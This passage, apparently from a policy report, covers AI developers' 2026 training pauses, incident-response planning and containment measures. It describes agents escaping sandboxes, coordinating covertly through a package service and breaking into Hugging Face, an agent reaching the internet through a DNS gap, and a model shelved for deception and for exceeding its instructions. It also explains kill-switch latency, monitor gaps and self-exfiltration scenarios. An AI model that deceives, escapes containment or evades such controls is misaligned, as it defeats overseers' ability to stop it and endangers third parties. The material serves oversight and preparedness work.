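| Lower limit | More protective than that rival | At least as protective as competitors |
| What outsiders can check | The rival's release and OpenAI's announcement | Very little, because the best models are secret |

The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause is that its safeguards prevent less harm once the same capability is available elsewhere without them. This is persuasive for misuse, because a terrorist will use whichever model is easiest to exploit. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a model that might escape adds to the danger even if a rival's model might escape too.

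If two companies both had OpenAI's clause, neither could lower its safeguards below the other's. The least careful developer without such a clause would determine how far both could lower them. If two companies both had Anthropic's clause, each might honestly believe that it had no lead. Then neither would have promised to wait, even if both thought the risk was significant. A small lead that both could see would at least commit one of them to waiting.

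### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's clause has so far mattered less than the behaviour of its models. After they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and delayed its largest planned run for longer.

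When OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause on August 18, it cited both the break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might have Critical cyberattack ability. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Yet OpenAI dates the pause to the aftermath of the break-in, so the break-in was probably the more immediate cause.

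| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped the riskiest research uses of its frontier models after the break-in |
| August 7 | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical; paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause; largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
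| September 20 | Stopped a training run after an agent reached the public internet |
| About September 25 | Paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| September 28 | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | Resumed training |

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development at the Critical level only until it has specified adequate safeguards. Forlini describes this as a commitment to pause development at that level, which leaves out the condition for ending the halt. OpenAI listed stricter controls in the same announcement in which it said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet those controls and let the rest continue. This fits the framework's wording, but the wording is weak because a company can end the halt by describing safeguards in a document. A stricter clause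 would require the safeguards to be working before development resumed.

The partial pause let teams bring their work back one piece at a time, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the more secure systems first. A total halt would also have stopped that research when the company needed it.

OpenAI restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Twenty-three days later, on September 20, an agent in a search-based training task reached a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses. This may not have been the same run, but the episode suggests that OpenAI had been too confident in its containment in August.

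IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." When that assumption proved false, the argument for continuing no longer held, and OpenAI stopped the run that day. It took about five more days to pause the other work that relied on the same assumption. A developer could shorten that delay by identifying in advance which activities depend on each assumption, so that they all stop when it fails.

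Hours before the wider pause, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI added that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

Before ending the second pause, OpenAI had to meet two conditions it had set itself. It had to confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. The AI agents that did the red-teaming found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on October 1, this time offline, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

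Staff can check whether the condition about the gap has been met, but "more red-teaming" has no natural end. Any flaws the agents find show that the exercise was useful, but also suggest that others remain. OpenAI could have said in advance that training would resume only after, for instance, 3,000 varied escape attempts in a row had failed. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but staff under pressure to restart would find it harder to dispute. The pause lasted less than a week, so a clear target needn't mean a long delay.

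### Anthropic's pause and the model OpenAI shelved

On August 14, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of them Mythos 5's attack on a real software project in the UK test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two companies' accounts. The timing of Anthropic's statements implies that the pause was probably already under way when it said none was needed. Both statements can be true, because a company may pause when its policy doesn't require it, but anyone relying on the first would have misjudged what Anthropic was doing.

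These pauses fit neither side's case well in the argument about commitments. Anthropic paused even though it had withdrawn its general promise to do so. OpenAI still had a halt clause, but its first pause seems to have been a response to an incident more than to a test result. In each case, actual misbehaviour triggered the pause, which a capability threshold was supposed to do. Misbehaviour is a poor substitute for a threshold because it prompts a pause only after a failure, and the next failure may be larger.

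Shelving a finished model is probably harder than pausing a training run, because by then the company has spent the money and may have set a release date. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its original instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

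None of OpenAI's capability thresholds required it to withhold the model, since they concern what a model can do, not whether it deceives people. The company applied its own standard for behaviour shortly before a launch, when commercial pressure should have been near its strongest. That counts against the view that companies will always find a reason to release. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to offer, so it was giving up an improvement, not its main product. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't by itself stop staff from using it.

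OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra four weeks earlier shows how much such choices depend on the tests. OpenAI had built traps, based on the Hugging Face incident, that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but Astra did worse than Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. Both results can be right because the scenarios differed, but a decision maker who had seen only one set would have wrongly expected the same ranking in the other.

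The Astra decision also meant accepting some risk of misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's own refusals (1 − 0.915^10).

OpenAI relied on its other safeguards to catch such attempts. The chief executive, or whoever makes the decision, needs to see a figure like this for all the safeguards combined.

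### Why a developer may not stop alone

A simple game with invented numbers shows why two developers may both continue even though each would prefer that both pause. Developers A and B each have a powerful model with unfinished safeguards. If both pause or both continue, each earns $10 billion. If only one continues, it takes customers from the other and earns $16 billion, while the other earns $4 billion. Each developer that continues adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each company $30 billion.

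If A continues while B pauses, the chance of disaster is 10%, so the expected loss is $3 billion each. A is left with $13 billion and B with $1 billion. If both continue, the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $6 billion each, and each is left with $4 billion.

| Expected result, in billions of dollars | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 10, B 10 | A 1, B 13 |
| A continues | A 13, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

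Whatever B does, A gains $3 billion by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and end up with $4 billion each, although they could have had $10 billion. This can happen even if neither is reckless or doubts the danger.

Now suppose a government fines any developer that continues $5 billion.

| With a $5 billion fine | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 10, B 10 | A 1, B 8 |
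| A continues | A 8, B 1 | A −1, B −1 |

Pausing is now better for each company whatever the other does, and if both pause, neither pays the fine. The rule works only if somebody can enforce it. If inspectors catch half of violations, the expected fine is $2.5 billion, which is less than the $3 billion gain from continuing, so both companies go back to racing. To make pausing the better choice at that detection rate, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion.

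A developer outside the rule weakens it further. Suppose this outsider always continues, adds another ten points to the risk, and takes $4 billion from each company that pauses. If A and B both pause, each now expects $3 billion:

10 − 4 − (0.1 × 30) = 3

If they both continue, the risk is 30% and each expects $1 billion. Pausing together is still better, but the benefit has fallen from $6 billion each to $2 billion. Trump's argument against slowing American companies is about such an outsider. According to Condon, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. However, he had agreed that week with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers.

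The real pauses show that the game understates the reasons to pause. In the game, a disaster costs each company $30 billion. If it cost each more than $60 billion, a company would do better to pause even if the other continued. A company may also lose few customers during a short pause, especially if it keeps working on its products, as OpenAI did. Continuing also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to avoid another scandal as well as to avoid falling behind.

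OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have paused at around the same time, which is the best outcome in the table. But they did not announce their pauses until weeks after the incidents, so neither could have used the other's announcement as a reason to pause. Companies that want to encourage each other to pause should announce their own pauses as soon as they begin.

### Proposals for slowing down together

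More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that followed the summer's incidents and asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan reports that both companies endorsed the letter within hours. People can support building such a mechanism without agreeing that it is time to slow down.

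Some in the industry credited the letter with the pauses that followed. The incidents that prompted the letter would also explain them, so the letter's effect is hard to judge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Under such a system, each company would know beforehand when its rival had to stop and could verify that it did.

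Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they take it by choice or because they have to, rather than a fixed delay. This avoids needless waiting when the safeguards are ready, but somebody has to set the standards and judge whether a company has met them, which makes compliance much harder to check than with a cruder, fixed delay.

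Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait is meant for the point where AI progress could start to speed itself up. If a new generation of models takes 180 days to build, a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens the cycle to between 240 and 270 days and cuts the number of generations in a year by a quarter to a third. If AI shortens the building time to 60 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to between 120 and 150 days and cuts the number by half or more. The rule therefore slows development most when development is fastest, which is an advantage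 over a single pause of a set length.

Two or three months is a short time for building safeguards, though, so a developer would still have to start early. A company might also train a series of models, each only slightly better than the one before, and argue that none is "much stronger" and so none triggers the wait. To prevent this, the law would need to define "much stronger" relative to the last model that had completed a wait.

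David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because a large company can spread the cost of evaluators and risk assessments over billions of dollars in revenue, while a new one can't, and companies already at the frontier have the most to gain from rules that keep others out. Lehane, on OpenAI's behalf, also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state laws until Congress acts.

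The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A wait that applies only to much stronger models delays the companies that have them and gives the others time to catch up. Broad paperwork requirements would do more to protect the leaders. Lawmakers could reduce that effect by applying the rules only to highly capable models, as Lehane's phrase "capability-based" suggests, and by paying for the evaluators with a fee that rises with a company's spending on computing power. A rule that benefits Anthropic may still be a good rule, but the benefit is a good reason for someone else to write it.

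## Preparing and rehearsing an emergency response

Managers can usually take a few days to decide whether to pause a model. In an emergency, a safeguard has already failed, and the people on duty have to act within minutes or hours without knowing what the model has done or whether it has finished. They don't have time to work out who is allowed to switch things off, so a response plan specifies this in advance.

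OpenAI's governance framework describes the stages of its internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff detect a possible incident, rate its severity, investigate and contain it, and report it if the law requires. Afterwards they fix the causes and may hold a retrospective. The description doesn't list the severity levels or name anyone who can declare an incident. The table shows one way to fill such gaps, with suggested owners that don't come from any company's plan.

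| Step | Owner | Main choice | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Safety engineer on call | False alarm or incident | Monitoring, a duty rota and a time limit for deciding |
| Judge severity | Incident lead | How much to stop and whom to wake | Written levels with examples |
| Contain | Incident lead; chief executive for withdrawing a product | Which measure to use | Tested switches and the authority to use them |
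| Notify | Head of legal | Whom to tell and by when | Contact lists and draft notices |
| Recover | Head of security | What to restore, rebuild or discard | Backups and logs that the model cannot reach |
| Decide on restart | Senior safety officer with no stake in the product | Restart, restart with limits, or retire the model | Written conditions for restarting |

### Detecting an incident and judging its severity

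OpenAI expects to learn of incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press and its own reviews of activity on and off its platform. Only automated monitoring is likely to be fast enough for an agent that acts every few seconds. In the system that OpenAI announced in August 2026, simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each word or word fragment. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity coming to light. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams together, and the alert must then be dismissed or the work paused within 30 minutes. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an agent acting every ten seconds can take 360 more actions.

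In the September 20 incident, staff noticed the agent quickly but took about two and a half hours to stop it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, so staff had to end it by hand. A faster detector would have made little difference. The engineer on call needs to know how to stop a run by hand and when to give up on the automatic stop.

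According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic focuses more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. Its monitoring system can delay a risky action and alert staff when it finds suspicious behaviour. This is an easy way to gain time, provided the monitor catches the action before it takes effect.

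An alert is also weak evidence of what happened. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, explains that an alert means only that somebody should review the agent's actions. The monitor can flag legitimate work and miss real problems.

Once staff have confirmed an incident, they have to decide whether it is an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for making this decision. It also found that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk. The report advises developers to write well-defined escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly.

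*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, proposes dividing the most serious incidents into adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against the people trying to control it, and accidental ones, in which people lose control for structural reasons, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. Accidents should be handled with circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that staff can quickly reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. In an adversarial incident, people should escalate deliberately, with more senior approval for each more drastic measure, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

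The distinction is sensible, but staff may not be able to make it in the first hour. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework but acknowledges that recognising the difference at that stage is very important. A company can begin by assuming an adversary, keeping its discussion of the incident away from the model and not using other copies of the same model to investigate. These first precautions take little effort, so the company loses little if the incident turns out to be an accident.

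Severity levels should depend on facts that staff can establish quickly. They can often find out within minutes whether the model is still running and whether anything has left the company's network, but learning why the model acted as it did may take weeks. The level should rise sharply if anything has left the network. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window" in which a capable system has just escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. After that, the system may have backup copies elsewhere.

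OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. A model that breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, could fall under both plans, so a company with two plans needs a rule for which team leads the response.

### Containment, from one job to the power grid

Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams described a range of containment measures in a 2023 paper on "deployment corrections", the changes a developer makes when a model proves dangerous after release. The table starts with the mildest measures and extends the range to ones that only governments could order. Gruetzemacher's three classes depend on how much infrastructure a measure disrupts. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre, class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure such as networks, and class 2 measures shut it down widely. The people listed in the second column are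 again suggestions.

| Measure | Who orders it | Class | Does it stop a copy running elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one conversation or job | Engineer on call | 0 | No |
| Restrict users, by blocking accounts or serving only vetted customers | Incident lead | 0 | No |
| Remove tools, so the model can answer questions but not run code or browse | Incident lead | 0 | No |
| Withdraw the model and move users to an older one | Chief executive | 0 | No |
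| Shut down the developer's computing | Chief executive | 0 or 1 | No |
| Cut off other companies' data centres or parts of the internet | Government | 1 | Sometimes |
| Shut down power or industrial production | Head of government | 2 | Perhaps, at catastrophic cost |

OpenAI carries out the mildest measure through Control Room, the central control system described earlier. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects every research job in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how a stop works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's number. The next time that job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily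 stores permissions instead of checking them afresh each time. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

In thirty-five seconds, an agent that acts every ten seconds can take three more actions. 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem, could take 30,000. Control Room also stops only the model's output, so staff have to find and stop any programs the agent has already started.

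Model output also stops if Control Room goes down or somebody tampers with it, so an agent can't free itself by disabling the switch. Gruetzemacher recommends the same design for circuit breakers. But a fault in Control Room can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once, and a company that finds this too expensive may be tempted to add a bypass. According to 凤凰网, the mechanism covers all frontier research jobs, and OpenAI is extending it to others. Models that customers use run on a separate, more centralised system with its own shutdown procedures.

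More drastic measures cost more and need stronger evidence. Suppose a company suspects an incident that, if real, would cause $1.5 billion in harm unless contained. Withdrawing the model for a day would prevent the harm but cost $30 million, so it is worth doing if the chance that the incident is real is above 2% ($30 million ÷ $1.5 billion). If stopping a single job would prevent the same harm for $3,000, it is worth doing if the chance is above one in 500,000. Engineers on call should therefore be able to stop a job on suspicion alone, without asking anyone. Before withdrawing a model, a company also needs to know which customers depend on it for something urgent and what they can use instead.

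Gruetzemacher suggests using the more drastic classes of measures once the damage to society exceeds roughly the damage the measures themselves would do. That keeps the response proportionate, but taken literally it acts too late when harm is growing fast. Suppose an incident has done $1 million in damage, the total doubles every six hours, and a shutdown would cost $1 billion. The damage would reach the threshold after about ten doublings, or 60 hours, and would be about $16 billion a day later. Decision makers should compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage they expect if they do nothing, not with the damage so far.

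### When a copy is out of reach

The measures a developer can take alone work only on computers it controls. If someone steals the weights, or the model copies itself to outside computers, the copy will keep working even after the developer withdraws its own version. The developer can't see who is using the copy, restrict those users, or restore safeguards that someone has removed. But it can still warn likely victims, help them fix the weaknesses the copy exploits, and ask hosting companies or the police to shut down the servers the copy runs on.

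A developer that releases a model openly gives up control of it from the first day, because even if it stops offering the files, it can't recall the ones people have already downloaded. Somani and colleagues add that anyone can modify such a model with little oversight, which also makes early warning harder.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that, in a recent attack on South Korean financial organisations, a hacker allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker also asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data. Anthropic can close an account that does this, but no company could have switched off the other models if the hacker was running downloaded copies.

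Even a successful shutdown may not end an adversarial incident. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that has split its weights across many home devices, along with a program that monitors the news and reassembles the system once people relax their guard. This is a remote possibility today because it would need a large number of stolen passwords and the reassembled system would run very slowly. But it explains why the framework includes a separate "threat neutralization" step between containing a system and lifting the restrictions, since reconnecting the network before that step could restart the incident.

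The last-resort options look poor. Gruetzemacher summarises a 2025 RAND analysis by Vermeer that considered three ways to stop a rogue AI worldwide: specialised AI tools, an internet shutdown, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics over a wide area. The AI tools are all hypothetical. One would hunt the rogue system, and another, "digital vermin", would spread quickly and compete with it for computing power. Vermeer was unsure that the vermin could compete and thought a complete global network shutdown would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, which could leave people with two systems to control.

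Shutting down electricity would probably harm billions of people by disrupting their food, water and medical care. Leaders would be very reluctant to do this, so a threat to do it may not be credible. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing society to survive a shutdown, starting with the food supply. Other measures would keep people able to order one. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass through software, and robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive an encrypted authorisation from people. These preparations would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or natural disaster, so they are worth considering even if an AI never escapes.

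### Telling governments and the public

Reporting deadlines vary by place and kind of harm. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares several of these deadlines.

| Place | Kind of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | "Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" | 24 hours |
| European Union | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
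| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| European Union | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's governor signed its law in December 2025. The European deadlines come from the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show some other way that it complies with the EU's binding AI law. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers less inclined to delay a report.

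The legal categories don't fit loss of control very well. A model that copies itself to an outside server might not put anyone in immediate danger or disrupt infrastructure, but a government would still want to know about it while the copy was easy to find. OpenAI's plan uses its own, broader definition of an incident and checks the legal criteria separately, so staff can start work before lawyers have decided how the law classifies the incident. Two subsidiaries share the legal responsibility, with OpenAI OpCo handling compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland handling it in the EU. During an incident, someone has to make sure that both have the same facts.

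Companies largely decide for themselves whether to tell the public about an incident. In early September 2026, OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI published its report on the agent that had reached a chatbot, five days after the event. Somani and colleagues want governments to consider mandatory reporting and to give developers' employees protected ways to raise concerns. Such protection would help employees report incidents that managers would prefer to treat as minor.

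### Recovering and deciding on restart

Recovery starts with finding everything the model changed. The security team cancels any logins the model used, looks for programs it left running and restores altered files from a backup it could not reach. The team should copy the logs and save the exact version of the model before cleaning up, because investigators will need both to establish the cause. OpenAI's plan requires investigators to determine the root cause, scope and impact before the company chooses longer-term fixes.

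Gruetzemacher recommends bringing systems back in a "safe mode" so that staff can run diagnostics before restoring normal operation. For a coding agent, this might mean working on a copy of the code with no network access for a few days. After an accident, a simple repair may be enough to restart the system, such as removing the channel through which a group of agents had been coordinating. After an adversarial incident, people should lift the restrictions one at a time and check the system after each change.

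The company may also decide not to restart. After the September incident, OpenAI resumed other training but said it would not resume training that model. Retiring a research model is easier to justify than retiring one that earns money, so the plan should set the conditions for retirement before anyone knows which model they will apply to. For models covered by the EU's AI law, OpenAI's framework also requires a new risk assessment and an updated model report if the incident has undermined the reasons for accepting a released model's risks.

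### Government emergency plans

The February 2025 version of China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and threats to network data. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases that China already uses for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health emergencies: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

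Officials therefore have an existing structure to work within in a crisis, but it is less developed for catastrophic AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues find that China's current AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators require developers to have safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which would strengthen prevention and early warning. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in prevention than in emergency response. The guidelines also apply to companies that provide AI services, so it is unclear how they would cover a model that has never been released.

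American politicians have focused on the power to switch models off. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Companies would have to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website. A rival Senate bill would leave control of the switch with the companies, but another senator blocked it in September. That month, California's governor told state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works.

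Stan reports that experts doubt an off switch would be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world designed to keep running when one part fails, and a company may not control all of them. A law could require developers to keep a list of every place where a model runs and to have contracts that let them stop it there. These measures would not help with stolen or openly released copies, but they would make it much easier to carry out an order to shut down a company's own model.

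In August 2026, the EU gained the power to inspect models due for release there, restrict their access to its market, and fine their developers. Restricting access could help contain a dangerous product but would do little about an incident inside a company's laboratory on another continent.

### What companies rehearse

Little is publicly known about how developers practise for an emergency. Curi reported in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a large cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months.

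The executives look for weaknesses in their response to worst-case scenarios, but their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. They expect a public revolt after a disaster and want to influence the laws that would follow. Educating lawmakers may well be useful, since those who don't understand the technology could pass bad laws in a hurry. But it prepares companies for the political aftermath, and engineers need a different kind of practice to respond to an alert.

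OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, and that it does not treat these scenarios as "inevitable". It didn't say how often it holds the exercises, who takes part or what it has learned from them. Anthropic declined to comment. Either company may rehearse technical emergencies thoroughly without saying so, and publishing every weakness an exercise exposes would be unwise. A company could still publish the date of each exercise, the kind of scenario, how long the main decisions took, and how many of the resulting fixes it has finished.

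### An invented exercise for the first 24 hours

In a tabletop exercise, decision makers talk through their response to an invented emergency while a facilitator gives them new information. In one hypothetical example, a company's coding agent has access to the code that tests new models, and customers use the same model that powers the agent. The model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, and the company's network limits outgoing data to 0.1 gigabytes a second. Unknown to the players, a transfer of the weights began 70 minutes before the first alert.

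| Time after alert | What the players learn | What they must decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The agent has used an old login to send encrypted files to a rented server | Is there an innocent explanation? | Engineer on call |
| 0:25 | Nobody can explain the transfer | Stop the agent now or use the last five minutes | Engineer on call |
| 0:30 | The agent has stopped, but files are still leaving | What else to cut off | Security team |
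| 0:50 | The transfer has stopped, and the files may contain model weights | How severe is this, and whom to wake? | Incident lead |
| 2:00 | Customers are using the same model with internet access | Remove its tools, withdraw it or leave it alone | Chief executive, who is on a flight |
| 5:00 | Old logs show a transfer of 2,100 gigabytes three weeks ago | What to do if a complete copy is outside | Incident lead and chief executive |
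| 9:00 | An attack from the rented server has shut down patient monitors at a Californian hospital | Whom to tell, and in what order | Head of legal |
| 12:00 | A reporter asks whether the model has escaped | What to say without knowing | Chief executive |
| 16:00 | The incident lead has been awake for 22 hours | Who takes over, and what they need to know | Incident lead |
| 20:00 | Sales staff want the model's tools back for a large customer | Restart or wait | Senior safety officer |
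| 24:00 | The rented server is offline, and nobody knows whether other copies exist | Which restrictions to keep for the next day | Everyone |

At half an hour, the players should discover that stopping the agent did not stop the program it had started. If they cut the connection at 50 minutes, the transfer has run for two hours and 720 gigabytes have left:

120 minutes × 60 × 0.1 = 720 gigabytes

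That is 36% of the weights, which isn't a working model. If they had taken two and a half hours, as OpenAI did in September, 66% would have left the network. The full copy would have been complete four hours and 23 minutes after the alert. Halving the speed at which data can leave the network would have extended that to almost ten hours, so a speed limit is a useful safeguard even though it blocks nothing by itself.

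Five hours in, the players discover a transfer of 2,100 gigabytes, which tests whether they change their plan. Until then, they could contain the incident by acting only inside the company. The transfer is large enough to hold the whole model, so they have to assume that a copy exists and that withdrawing the product won't stop it. They now need help from the server's owner, other hosting companies and the government. If they spend the next hour arguing about the product, the facilitator should write that down.

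The deadlines also change during the exercise. Suppose the lawyers treat the theft as reportable in New York and the EU, and count from the moment the company learned of each problem. On the first night, the earliest deadline is New York's, at about hour 73. The attack on the hospital then starts California's 24-hour clock at hour nine, so the earliest deadline becomes hour 33. A team that never updated its original calendar would be about 40 hours late. The company also needs to call the hospital immediately, whatever the law requires.

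The scenario puts the chief executive on a flight because plans often depend on one person being available. If nobody else at the company can withdraw the model, the players will find out at hour two of an exercise instead of during a real incident. The facilitator should record how long each decision took and whether the person who made it had the authority. Every problem needs an owner and a deadline. The next exercise should use a different scenario so that the players don't just learn the answers to this one.

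A company should also run live drills, because talking through an emergency can't show whether the equipment works. Players in September would probably have assumed that the automatic stop would end the training run, but it would not have. In a live drill, engineers start a harmless job on the real system, let it launch a few other programs, and then ask the person on call, without advance notice, to shut everything down.

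## What the 2026 incidents showed about the plans

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already had capability thresholds, isolated test environments, monitors and an incident response plan, so the break-in tested most of a developer's planning at once. The fullest account comes from two documents dated August 26, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. For the second, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning.

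### From a stray note to a break-in

During training, OpenAI let its agents install software packages from an internal service, but most of them were not supposed to reach the internet or contact each other. On May 12, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on that service asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By May 26, agents had also used it to reach the internet. In July, agents got online again by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed, and used them to get into Hugging Face's servers.

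The last column of the table counts from July 11, when the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | Distance from July 11 |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | 46 days before |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
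| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the package service, and shut it down | 6 days before |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed on a rebuilt service | 4 days before |
| July 17 | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the reported break-in had affected OpenAI's data | 6 days after |
| July 19 | Received an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | 8 days after |
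| July 20 | Connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face | 9 days after |
| July 21 | Told the public | 10 days after |

Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI added a few details on July 28, but only the August documents disclosed that its staff had seen the message board earlier. The technical report concludes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day, says "should have". "Should have" is fairer, since staff had twice seen agents breaking the rules of their environment and didn't need hindsight to recognize the problem.

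### What the plans covered

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks clearly required it to stop. OpenAI rated its models below Critical, the level at which the Preparedness Framework requires it to stop. Outside experts disputed that rating only after the break-in.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, two days after agents had used the package service to get online. The behaviour the internal team had just seen fits one of the framework's examples of loss of control, but the framework covers unreleased models only in some cases where a model evades oversight. These agents were evading oversight, but someone had to recognise that before the framework could be applied. A prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol contributed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that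 Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a prototype either.

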